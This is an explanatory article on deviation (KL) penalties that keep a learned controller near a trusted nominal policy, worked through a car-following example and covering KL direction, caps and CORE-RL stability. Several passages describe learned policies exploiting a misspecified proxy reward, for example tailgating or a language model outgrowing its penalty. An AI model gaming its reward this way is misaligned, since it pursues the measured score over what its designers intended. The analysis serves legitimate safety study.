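# Penalising a learned controller for departing from a trusted policy

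## What a nominal policy and a deviation penalty are

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. The method is attractive because it can find solutions that no engineer would have written down, but this also means that the people who run the controller may not know what it will do next. The score may also leave out something they care about. One remedy is to choose a *nominal policy*, a second controller that people already understand, such as an existing rule or an established human practice. The learner then loses points whenever it acts differently from the nominal policy, and this deduction is called the *deviation penalty*.

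### A car that follows another car

Consider a car following another along a single-lane road. The *state* is what its controller can measure at a given moment, here the gap to the car ahead and the speeds of both cars. The *action* is how hard to accelerate or brake. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state; in this field "policy" and "controller" mean much the same thing. The controller receives a *reward*, a number that the designers define, after each action. In *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019) trained a controller for one car in a chain of five, using recordings from a public road. Their reward penalised fuel consumption, collisions and near-collisions.

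Training aims at the *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

J(π) = average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here π is the policy, the average is over all random outcomes, and the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. A controller with a high return will therefore ease off the accelerator early when the car ahead begins to slow, if that saves fuel a few seconds later.

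A simple rule for the same task is to aim for a gap of 30 metres, accelerating when the gap is longer and braking when it is shorter. This rule is a natural nominal policy, written π0, because any engineer can read it and work out what the car will do if the leader brakes. (Other names for π0 are reference, base, prior and teacher policy.) But its performance is mediocre, because it responds to every small fluctuation and wastes fuel doing so. A learned controller can do better. In the simulations of *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021), a line of five cars under a learned controller smoothed out the speed swings of an erratic leader. Three such cars behind a recorded real leader also drove with less acceleration than the human drivers who had followed it. The deviation penalty is meant to gain some of that improvement while ensuring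 that most of what engineers know about the rule still applies.

### The penalised objective

With the penalty in place, training maximises

J(π) − λ · D(π, π0)

where D is some measure of the distance between the two policies and λ, the *penalty weight*, sets how much a unit of distance costs. Papers on language models usually write β for λ. At λ = 0 the penalty vanishes and the result is ordinary reinforcement learning, on which π0 has no influence. When λ is very large, almost any departure costs more than it could earn, and the best policy is practically π0 itself. In between, a departure survives training only if it earns more than it costs.

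The usual choice for D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For a single state it is

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π0(a) )

with the sum running over the actions a. In words, it is the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, averaged over what the learned policy does. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*.

Suppose the car has only two actions, "hold the gap" and "close up", and the nominal policy holds with probability 0.9 and closes up with probability 0.1. A learned policy that does each half the time has a divergence of

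0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

A policy that always closes up has a divergence of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats. If closing up earns a reward of 1, holding earns 0, and the car decides only once, the three policies score as follows.

| Policy | KL from π0 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (closes up 10% of the time) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
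| Even split | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Always closes up | 2.30 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.15 | −1.30 |

Of these three, the policy that always closes up wins at the two lower weights, the even split wins at 0.5, and the nominal policy wins at 1. (The best policy of all usually lies somewhere between such candidates, and an exact formula gives it.)

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. In the example, KL(π0 ‖ π) for the even split is 0.37 nats instead of 0.51. The order matters most for actions that the nominal policy almost never takes. With the learned policy first, raising an action's probability from one in a million to 1% gives a divergence of about 0.08 nats. Raising it from 50% to 51% gives 0.0002 nats, some 400 times less for a similar increase. If the learned policy sometimes takes an action that π0 never takes,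 the divergence is infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, consider this order the safety-conscious one, because measures that depend only on the difference between two probabilities can stay small while a rare and dangerous action becomes fairly common.

The infinite penalty is a problem for the 30-metre rule, which is deterministic and so gives zero probability to every acceleration except the one it chooses. Designers can avoid this by adding Gaussian noise to both controllers. If the noise has the same standard deviation σ for both, the KL divergence is the squared difference between their mean accelerations, divided by 2σ². With σ = 0.5 m/s², a learned controller that accelerates by 0.5 m/s² more than the rule is 0.5 nats away from it. Other designers penalise the squared difference directly, without using probabilities.

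The divergence adds up over a journey. A car that departs from π0 by 0.51 nats at each of a hundred decisions accumulates 51 nats in total. Some designers therefore set a *KL budget*, a fixed cap on the total for an episode, instead of penalising each nat.

The training program doesn't need to compute the full sum. It takes the action that the learned policy chose, looks up its probability under both policies, and subtracts λ times the log-ratio from the reward. For the even split above, each "close up" reduces the reward by 1.61λ, and each "hold" increases it by 0.59λ because π0 would have held more often. The penalty is therefore guaranteed not to be negative only on average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same recipe for language models, where each action is the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word.

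### Three claims for the penalty

People propose the penalty for three different reasons, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

First, it makes learning more reliable. Reinforcement learning is known to be erratic. Cheng and colleagues reproduce a plot of 100 training runs on one simulated walking task. The runs differed only in their random seeds and starting values, but the results ranged from high scores to failure. A known, workable controller might keep the search in a region where most runs succeed.

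The second is that it keeps behaviour predictable. An operator who knows the 30-metre rule should be able to guess what a controller that stays close to it will do, and notice when something has gone wrong.

The third claim concerns mistakes in the reward. Designers want to maximise a *true reward*, but they train on a *proxy reward* that they can measure. A proxy that counts fuel and collisions leaves out how frightening a two-metre gap is for the passengers. If the nominal policy never drives that close, a strong enough penalty should keep the learned one from doing so, even if slipstreaming would save fuel and raise the proxy reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) addresses a version of this problem. Its reward was itself a trained model, initially fitted to human judgements of text from the original language model. One purpose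 of its penalty was to stop the new model from producing text on which those judgements gave no guidance.

### Methods that resemble it

Many projects use a trusted policy only as a starting point. They copy π0 into the learner and then train on the reward alone, so nothing keeps the learner close to π0 during training. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, criticised earlier work on translation and dialogue for this, because reinforcement learning overwrote what the network had learned from data. Ziegler and colleagues started with an exact copy of a language model and trained it towards cheerful text with no penalty. It produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". In a pole-balancing task, Cheng and colleagues got lower rewards and more erratic learning from pre-training on their trusted controller than from their own method,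 which uses the trusted controller throughout.

A deviation penalty is easier to confuse with *trust-region* methods, because the formulas look nearly the same. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced TRPO, which caps the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one at each update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced its successor, PPO, which either removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set ratio, typically 20%, or subtracts a KL penalty. But both methods compare the new policy with the learner's own previous version, which the algorithm replaces after every round.

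Such a limit controls how far the policy moves in each update, but not how far it moves over many updates. Schulman and colleagues report a divergence of about 0.02 for one update on a simulated hopping robot. In the two-action example, ten updates of that size are enough to raise the probability of "close up" from 10% to 90%, which puts the policy 1.76 nats from the nominal one. The limit is meant to keep training from collapsing, and it does that well. On seven simulated robot tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 with its ratio limit and −0.39 with no limit, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. These tests involved no trusted policy, so they provide no evidence about whether the limit keeps a controller near one.

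The notation adds to the confusion because π_old has two meanings. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) and *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) both present PPO with a penalty of β times a KL divergence from π_old, the previous policy. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), π_old is the fixed, original pretrained model. Ziegler and colleagues combine PPO, which limits each step, with a fixed penalty, which limits the total distance. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference model in language-model training is usually static but can be an earlier checkpoint of the same training run. If the developer keeps updating it, the penalty becomes more like a trust region.

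In work on *safety filters*, "nominal" means almost the opposite. A filter sits between a controller and the machine, and changes an action only when that action would lead somewhere unsafe. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (2023) states the problem as finding the policy closest to π_nom that never enters a given set of unsafe states, where π_nom performs well but may be dangerous. So the nominal controller is the learned one, and what is trusted is somebody's description of what is unsafe. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (2026) proves, for one broad class of filters, that the filter doesn't change a learned action that already meets the safety conditions. A filter on the car might forbid gaps under five metres and permit any style of driving above that, including styles no engineer has seen before. A deviation penalty also penalises those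 unfamiliar styles, but it forbids an action outright only if π0 gives that action zero probability.

Filters can also have side effects. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that adding a filter to a stable controller can leave the system circling endlessly or stuck at an unintended point. In a robot experiment in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter that kept the arm from spilling a bag's contents also kept it from lifting the bag.

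*Pure imitation* uses no reward. The learner tries to copy a demonstrator from examples, so at best it reaches the policy that a very large λ would produce. Jaques and colleagues found this insufficient because networks that had only learned to predict the next note wrote melodies that wandered and had no theme. They wanted to keep what the networks had learned from the data and correct particular faults with a reward. Imitation can still supply the nominal policy. For example, a pretrained language model, which imitates human text, commonly serves as π0.

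Finally, some researchers penalise *side effects*, which are changes in the world rather than differences in conduct. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares what the agent can still bring about after an action with what it could have brought about had it done nothing. Flattening a roadside barrier would count heavily, because the car cannot put it back. Braking a little harder than the 30-metre rule would count for next to nothing, though a deviation penalty would count it. The two approaches become more alike when doing nothing is a poor baseline, because the baseline that replaces it is in effect a nominal policy. For example, a car with nobody steering soon leaves the road, and the 2018 paper suggests "following the road" as a better standard of inaction, though it notes that such standards are hard to define in general.

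### Origins

The mathematics comes from control theory in the 2000s, where it had a different purpose. Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen, working separately, looked for control problems that a computer could solve exactly. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains Todorov's formulation, in which the controller directly chooses the probability of each next state. It is penalised by the KL divergence between its choice and the "passive dynamics", which is how the system behaves when left alone. The problem would be trivial without this penalty, because the controller would jump straight to the best state. The penalty also makes the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that follow, linear and much easier to solve. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014)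 dates this class of problems to Todorov's work of 2006. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, then wrote the whole control objective as a KL divergence and named the approach KL control. The reference behaviour in these papers did not have to be trusted, and in one of Kappen and colleagues' examples, a block-stacking puzzle, it consists of moving blocks at random.

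Jaques and colleagues used a reference policy worth preserving, a network trained on melodies, and based the reward on rules of music theory. Listeners found the resulting tunes significantly more pleasing than the original network's. The same method was also used to generate drug-like molecules. Two 2019 papers took the idea in directions that most later work has followed. Cheng and colleagues used engineered controllers as the reference for balancing a pole, following another car and driving a simulated racing car. Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the penalty to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and trained it on people's choices between samples of text. When the model was trained on 5,000 such comparisons, human judges preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% for vivid description. Five years later, Cohen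 and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty or constraint of this kind, and named ChatGPT as the most prominent example.

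## How the penalty changes the best policy

The table for the car that decides only once compared three ready-made policies, but training can settle on any probabilities. Under a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the best ones. The formula multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, so halving the penalty's weight can move the best policy from close to π0 to far from it.

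### The exponential tilt

For a single decision, the penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(a)·r(a) − λ · Σ π(a)·ln( π(a) / π0(a) )

where r(a) is the reward for action a. Since r(a) equals λ·ln(exp(r(a)/λ)), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −λ · Σ π(a)·ln( π(a) / [π0(a)·exp(r(a)/λ)] )

The quantities in square brackets do not usually add up to 1, so they are not yet a policy. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, makes them one:

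π*(a) = π0(a)·exp(r(a)/λ) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = λ·ln Z − λ·KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive, and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the single best policy, and its score is λ·ln Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result in much this way, using only the fact that a KL divergence cannot be negative. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula by calculus. If imperfect training produces some other policy, the last equation implies that its score falls short of the best by exactly λ times its divergence from π*, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out.

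Statisticians call π* an *exponential tilt* of π0. For the car that chose between holding its gap and closing up, the tilted policy closes up 94% of the time at λ = 0.2, 45% at λ = 0.5 and 23% at λ = 1. Its scores are 0.55, 0.25 and 0.16, each slightly better than the best of the three ready-made candidates.

A third action makes the effect of λ easier to see. Suppose the nominal policy holds the gap with probability 0.90, closes up with probability 0.09 and tailgates with probability 0.01, and that the rewards are 0, 1 and 3 because driving in the leader's slipstream saves fuel. At λ = 1 the three products are 0.90, 0.09·e = 0.245 and 0.01·e³ = 0.201. Dividing each by their total, 1.346, gives 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15 as the best policy's probabilities. The table repeats the calculation for other weights.

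| λ | Hold | Close up | Tailgate | Average reward | KL from π0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 2.28 | 2.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 2.99 | 4.57 |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 turns a car that mostly holds its gap into one that mostly tailgates. The nominal policy makes holding 90 times as likely as tailgating. The reward multiplies the odds of tailgating by exp(3/λ), which is about 20 at λ = 1 and 403 at λ = 0.5. The two actions are equally likely at λ = 3/ln 90 ≈ 0.67, and tailgating is more likely below that. Good behaviour in a test at λ = 1 is therefore little evidence of good behaviour at λ = 0.5. The formula contains the reward only as r/λ, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ.

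*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for such a flip. Two actions become equally likely when the difference in their rewards equals λ times the difference in the logarithms of their nominal probabilities. In one of the paper's simulations, the rule predicted a switch between two high-reward regions at a weight of 0.132, and the trained policy switched at a weight between 0.15 and 0.10. Much smaller weights are common in language-model training. At 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two answers with equal nominal probability more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

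The tilt does not change the ratio between the probabilities of two actions that earn the same reward, so that ratio stays what it was under π0, whatever the weight. GX-Chen and colleagues stress this for mathematics problems, where every correct answer typically earns 1. Training makes correct answers more common, but it does not change how common one correct solution is relative to another. An action with zero probability under π0 also stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any finite factor gives zero.

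### Many decisions in a row

A real car makes thousands of decisions, and each one affects which decisions come later. The Bellman equation therefore has to count later penalties as well as later rewards. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, state the penalised version for simulated robots, with a planning program's choices as π0:

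Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · average of [ Q(s′, a′) − λ·ln( π(a′|s′) / π0(a′|s′) ) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the policy takes there, and the average is over both. Q(s, a) is thus the reward for taking action a in state s plus all later rewards, less the penalties for all later departures. In each state the learner faces the one-step problem again, with Q in place of r, so the same formula solves it:

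π*(a|s) is proportional to π0(a|s)·exp(Q*(s, a)/λ)

V*(s) = λ · ln Σ π0(a|s)·exp(Q*(s, a)/λ)

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · average of V*(s′)

V*(s) is the best penalised score available from state s. When λ is very small, V*(s) is close to the highest Q in that state, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. It approaches the average Q under π0, which is the score the nominal policy would get, as λ becomes very large.

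The best policy under the penalty can depart from the nominal policy at a step that earns nothing, if doing so makes a later departure possible. Suppose the car must first choose between staying back, with nominal probability 0.9, and moving up, with probability 0.1. Neither earns anything immediately. Staying back leads to nothing further, but moving up leads to the three-way choice in the table. With λ = 0.5 and no discounting, that choice is worth 0.5·ln 5.60 = 0.86. The car therefore moves up with probability 0.1·5.60/(0.9 + 0.1·5.60) = 0.38 and ends up tailgating in 0.38 × 0.72 = 28% of journeys, compared with 0.1% under the nominal policy.

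The quantity exp(V*/λ) for the first state is 0.9·1 + 0.1·5.60, a weighted sum of the same quantity for the states that follow. This linearity attracted Todorov to the method. It depends on each action always having the same result in a given state and on there being no discounting. Under those conditions, tilting each decision is also equivalent to tilting whole journeys, which multiplies each journey's nominal probability by exp(total reward/λ). The two differ when outcomes are partly random, because tilting whole journeys would make lucky outcomes more likely, and the controller cannot influence luck.

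The penalties add up to a divergence between whole journeys as well. Nazari, Jahani and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Forget Your Teacher*, define the distance in this way, between the probabilities that the learner and a trusted "teacher" give to each complete sequence of states and actions. The workings of the world affect both probabilities equally and cancel out, leaving the sum of the log-ratios for the individual actions. (Some designers compare instead the policies' *occupancy measures*, the share of time each policy spends in each state, often with a different distance called the χ² divergence.)

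### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The tilting formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a prior probability times the strength of the evidence gives, after rescaling, a posterior probability. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula this way for language models, with the nominal policy as the prior, exp(r/λ) as the strength of the evidence, and the tilted policy as the posterior. In their example, the reward for a text is the logarithm of the probability that it is inoffensive. At λ = 1, the best policy is the original model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

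The same reading applies to the car. Subtracting 3 from every reward leaves the tilted policy unchanged and puts exp(r/λ) between 0 and 1, so it can serve as an acceptance probability. An engineer could then sample from the policy for λ = 1 without any training by drawing an action from π0, accepting it with probability 0.05 if it is "hold", 0.14 if it is "close up" and 1 if it is "tailgate", and drawing again after each rejection. About one draw in 15 is accepted. At λ = 0.5 the acceptance probabilities are squared, as if the same evidence had been counted twice, and only one draw in 72 is accepted. A lower weight therefore treats the reward as stronger evidence about what to do, which is overconfident if the reward is wrong.

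Korbak and colleagues use this Bayesian view to explain why the penalty is there. Without it, the best policy produces only the texts with the highest reward, perhaps a single one. They call this *distribution collapse* and argue that it would be a fault even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, since nobody wants a language model that can write only one thing. The Bayesian view also separates the failure of choosing the wrong target distribution from the failure of training a model that doesn't match the target. They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for language models, because training on reward alone degrades the text while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. That is a reasonable point about what keeps the text fluent, but it does not make the reward better evidence, and they acknowledge that they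 take the reward model as given.

They also concede that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as λ, and that it does not yet explain why reward in earlier experiments grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. The tilting formula does produce this pattern when the rewards under π0 are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is σ, the tilt raises the average reward by σ²/λ and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2λ²) nats, so the gain is σ·√(2·KL). But a policy partway through training need not be the best one for any λ, so this is at most part of the explanation.

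### Squared distance

Many physical controllers choose a number instead of picking from a list. Suppose the trusted controller would steer u0 = 2 degrees to the left, the reward is highest at u* = 6 degrees, and it falls off with the square of the distance from there. With a squared penalty, the best angle minimises

(u − u*)² + λ·(u − u0)²

Setting the derivative, 2(u − u*) + 2λ(u − u0), to zero gives

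u = (u* + λ·u0) / (1 + λ)

which is a weighted average of the two angles. At λ = 1 the car steers 4 degrees and loses (4 − 6)² = 4 units of reward compared with the optimum. At λ = 3 it steers 3 degrees and loses 9. The trusted controller itself loses 16, so going half of the way recovers three quarters of the loss. There is no sudden reversal here: lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 moves the angle only from 4 to 4.67 degrees. This smoothness depends on the reward having a single rounded peak. With a second, higher peak at 20 degrees, the best angle could jump from one to the other as λ fell.

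Cheng and colleagues build the weighted average into their controller, which they call a *mixed policy*, and prove that it solves this minimisation problem. The proof treats the learned action u* as fixed, but in their algorithm the learned component trains on the results of the mixed controller. The averaging doesn't stop that component from outputting 10 degrees, which at λ = 1 averages with 2 to give the full 6. The averaging restrains the car only if the learned action has a limited range.

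For two controllers with equal Gaussian noise, one centred on u and the other on u0, the KL divergence is this squared distance divided by 2σ², as in the earlier example of the car's acceleration. The reason lies in the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities at action a, which is

[ (a − u0)² − (a − u)² ] / (2σ²)

Over the learned policy's actions, the first square averages σ² + (u − u0)² and the second averages σ², so only (u − u0)² remains in the numerator. A KL penalty on such controllers is therefore a squared penalty whose strength depends on the noise. The penalty for steering 2 degrees away from the trusted angle is 2 nats when σ is 1 degree and 200 nats when σ is 0.1 degrees. If the two policies have different noise levels, the strength depends on the nominal policy's noise. The 2022 paper *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*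 shows the practical consequence.

In that paper's main test, the nominal policy's average action achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and only the policy's noise level varied. As the noise shrank towards zero, the penalty and the training updates exploded, learning became unstable and returns fell.

### Which direction of KL

In this literature, KL(π ‖ π0), with the learned policy first, is called the *reverse* KL divergence, and KL(π0 ‖ π) is called the *forward* one. The reverse divergence forbids actions that the nominal policy never takes. The forward divergence forbids dropping any action that the nominal policy does take, but it does not directly penalise new ones. Nazari and colleagues use the reverse divergence for their theory but the forward one in most of their experiments, because they want the learned policy to be able to do things that the nominal policy never does.

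GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy under a forward penalty. If the highest reward is available among the actions that π0 takes, it is

π(a) = λ·π0(a) / (Λ − r(a))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the car with three actions and λ = 1, Λ is about 3.015 and the probabilities are 0.30, 0.04 and 0.66. The car tailgates 66% of the time, against 15% under the reverse penalty with the same weight.

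The gap widens when a forbidden action has a high reward. If we add a fourth action, overtaking on the hard shoulder, with a reward of 5 and a nominal probability of zero, the reverse penalty keeps its probability at zero for every positive λ. Under the forward penalty at λ = 1, the best policy gives the three familiar actions probabilities of 0.18, 0.02 and 0.005 and overtakes on the hard shoulder 79% of the time. The forward penalty is therefore the wrong choice for anyone who trusts π0 because of what it never does. The two penalties are easy to mix up in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO, a popular training method for language models, may have used the forward penalty when its designers meant to use the reverse.

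If the nominal policy is deterministic, any departure from it makes the reverse divergence infinite. The forward divergence is infinite only if the learner never does what the nominal policy would do, so the learner can keep it finite by choosing at random and following the nominal policy some of the time. Nazari and colleagues consider such randomness a safety problem in its own right. Their remedy lets the learner disagree completely with the nominal policy in a set percentage of the states it visits.

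### Total variation

A simpler distance is *total variation*, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one policy into the other. In the three-action example, the tilted policy for λ = 1 moves 0.23 away from holding, with 0.09 going to closing up and 0.14 to tailgating. A learner with a total-variation cap of 0.23 would move all of it to tailgating, because total variation counts all moved probability equally, wherever it goes. The probabilities of holding, closing up and tailgating would then be 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If overtaking on the hard shoulder were possible, all 0.23 would go there instead.

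Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a policy earns as much reward as possible within a total-variation cap, every action it takes more often than π0 does is reward-optimal, meaning no other action leads to a higher expected total. Suppose some action had become more likely without being optimal. Moving a little of its probability to an optimal action would raise the expected reward without increasing the distance, so the policy could not have been the best within the cap.

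When the reward is wrong and the behaviour that maximises it is harmful, the theorem implies that the best policy under the cap makes only the harmful actions more frequent, even if π0 is perfectly trustworthy. A cap of 0.23 guarantees that no event becomes more than 23 percentage points more likely. That may be enough when the worst outcome is a little wasted fuel, but it is poor protection against a crash that π0 would never cause.

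### A penalty or a hard cap

Designers can also cap the KL divergence and train the learner to maximise reward within the cap. A policy that is best under a penalty is also best under a cap equal to its own divergence, because any policy within the cap with a higher average reward would also have scored higher under the penalty. In the three-action example, the tilted policy for λ = 1 has an average reward of 0.63, the highest possible within 0.33 nats of π0.

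The converse requires further assumptions. It holds for a single decision when the probabilities can be chosen freely. As λ falls, the divergence of the tilted policy rises smoothly from 0 towards 4.61 nats, the divergence of a policy that always tailgates, so every cap in between corresponds to some weight. Cheng and colleagues prove the equivalence for the squared distance, where both terms are convex and the trusted controller always satisfies the cap.

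A penalty can fail to select the policy that a cap would when the options are more restricted. Suppose an engineer must pick one of three fixed controllers, at distances 0, 4 and 10 from the trusted one, with rewards 0, 1 and 5. A cap of 4 selects the middle one. No penalty weight λ does, because the middle controller beats the first only if λ is below 0.25 and beats the third only if λ is above 0.67. *Position* (2025), which argues for caps throughout deep learning, explains that a fixed weight can miss the best policy within the cap wherever the curve of reward against distance bends upward, and that checking for such bends means solving the capped problem first. With neural networks, the curve is not guaranteed to be free of them. Nazari and colleagues handle a cap by adjusting λ slowly while the policy trains, but they prove only that this finds a locally best policy when training starts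 near one.

Even where each cap has a matching weight, the match holds only for one set of rewards. Suppose the learner discovers a way of tailgating that earns 30 instead of 3. With λ fixed at 1, the best policy now tailgates almost always, but with the cap fixed at 0.33 nats, it tailgates about 17% of the time, barely more than before. Cohen and colleagues met this problem when they trained a language model with a fixed penalty per token. Once the model found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became negligible. A penalty large enough to prevent this kept the model from learning anything. They switched to a KL budget for the whole episode and designed the network so that it could not exceed the remaining budget.

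A cap has the opposite weakness, because it allows departures within the limit however little reward they add. With rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.03, a penalty of λ = 1 leaves the nominal policy almost unchanged, but a cap of 0.33 nats gives the same policy as it did for rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The car then tailgates 15% of the time for almost no benefit.

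## Staying near an engineered controller

Reliable learning can mean that separate training runs produce controllers that perform about equally well, or that the machine remains *stable*, staying near its working point even while the controller is still learning. Cheng and colleagues address both with CORE-RL, an algorithm that combines a neural network with an engineered controller. Their evidence is stronger for averaging the two controllers' actions than for penalising the distance between them.

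### Averaging two controllers

CORE-RL starts from a nominal controller u0 that an engineer has designed from a rough model of the machine. At each moment the machine carries out the mixed policy introduced earlier,

u = 1/(1+λ) · uθ + λ/(1+λ) · u0

where uθ is the network's action. At λ = 4, the network supplies 20% of the action and the nominal controller 80%. After each episode, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the network from the recorded states, actions and rewards. The nominal controller never changes, and it remains part of the finished product.

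Training runs produce different networks because each run estimates the direction of improvement from a limited sample of episodes. Noise in that estimate affects the network's parameters and therefore its actions. Mixing multiplies the network's action by 1/(1+λ), which multiplies the variance by (1/(1+λ))². At λ = 4, the variance falls to 1/25 of its original value and the standard deviation to 1/5, so if the network's push on a cart typically varies by 10 newtons between runs, the actual push varies by 2.

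The result is correct but limited. It covers a single update, takes the noise in the estimate as given, and concerns actions instead of rewards. It would also hold for a useless nominal controller, since mixing in any fixed action reduces the noise.

Mixing in the nominal controller also introduces bias. According to the same theorem, once the network has converged, the mixed policy's distance from the best policy is at most λ/(1+λ) times the nominal controller's distance from it. At λ = 4, up to 80% of that distance can remain. The theorem measures distance by total variation, and its proof averages the two policies' probabilities, whereas the algorithm averages their actions. In the earlier steering example, with a nominal angle of 2 degrees, a best angle of 6 and λ = 1, averaging probabilities would give the best angle half of the time. Averaging actions always gives 4 degrees, so the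 total variation from the best policy is 1, which exceeds the stated bound of one half. The corresponding bound on the angle holds, because 4 degrees is half as far from 6 as 2 degrees is. If the network overshoots, the remaining bias can be even smaller.

If the nominal controller would pass an obstacle on the left and the network would pass it on the right, averaging their actions steers the car into it. A KL penalty on the action probabilities would let the car choose one side or the other.

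### The learned part as a disturbance

The mixed policy can also be written as

u = u0 + (uθ − u0)/(1+λ)

so the machine follows the nominal controller plus a fraction of the disagreement. Engineers already design controllers to withstand unknown pushes, such as gusts of wind, up to some size. If the disagreement has a limit, the learned part is one more push of this kind.

A simplified car shows how the argument works. Let s be the error in the gap to the car ahead, in metres, and suppose the controller directly sets how fast the gap changes. The nominal controller is u0 = −k·s, which closes a larger error faster. Errors in the engineer's model add an unknown amount d, of at most C_D, and the network disagrees with the nominal controller by at most Cπ. Then

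ds/dt = −k·s + d + (uθ − u0)/(1+λ)

The error shrinks whenever the first term outweighs the other two, which is certain when

|s| > [ C_D + Cπ/(1+λ) ] / k

With k = 1 per second, C_D = 0.2 m/s and Cπ = 2 m/s, the error settles within 2.2 metres at λ = 0 and within 0.6 metres at λ = 4. Increasing λ further never brings this limit below 0.2 metres, because the model's errors remain.

Cheng and colleagues prove a version of this for machines with many state variables. Their nominal controller comes from *H∞ control*, a standard method that designs for the worst disturbance. The method also yields a matrix P, from which they build a measure of distance from the working point, V = sᵀPs. They show that V falls whenever

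‖s‖ > (1/σ) · [ 2‖P‖·C_D + 2‖PB‖·Cπ/(1+λ) ]

where B describes how actions move the state, and σ is larger for a more robust nominal controller. The state therefore moves into a region around the working point and stays there, whatever the network has learned so far. (The theorem names the ball given by the formula as that region. Strictly, the argument establishes it for the smallest ellipsoid of constant V that encloses the ball, because the state can leave the ball briefly while V is falling.)

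The proof requires a nominal controller that stabilises the machine throughout the states concerned, a limit on the model's errors there, and a limit on how far the network's output can differ from the controller's. This last limit has to come from the network's range of outputs, because a penalty in the training objective discourages large differences but doesn't rule them out. The final region must also lie inside the set of states where the nominal controller works. If the model is poor or λ is low, the formula can give a region larger than that set, and the guarantee no longer holds. Stability also doesn't imply safety, since the region can include states where the machine collides with something.

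Some control theorists avoid the problem by restricting the learner to controllers that are all stable. *React to Surprises* (2025) develops a flexible class of such controllers, so stability no longer depends on the reward, the data or the learning algorithm. A controller from such a class can behave quite differently from a trusted one and still be stable.

### Three simulated tests

Cheng and colleagues first tested CORE-RL on *cart-pole*, a simulated task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. They designed the H∞ controller from a simplified model with errors of about 60% in the masses and lengths. For each value of λ, they trained with a standard algorithm, DDPG, using six different random seeds. DDPG alone learned slowly and erratically. Rewards were highest at a λ of about 4. Above that, the variance kept falling, but so did the reward. The largest deviation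 from the working point during training also shrank as λ rose, as the theorem predicts.

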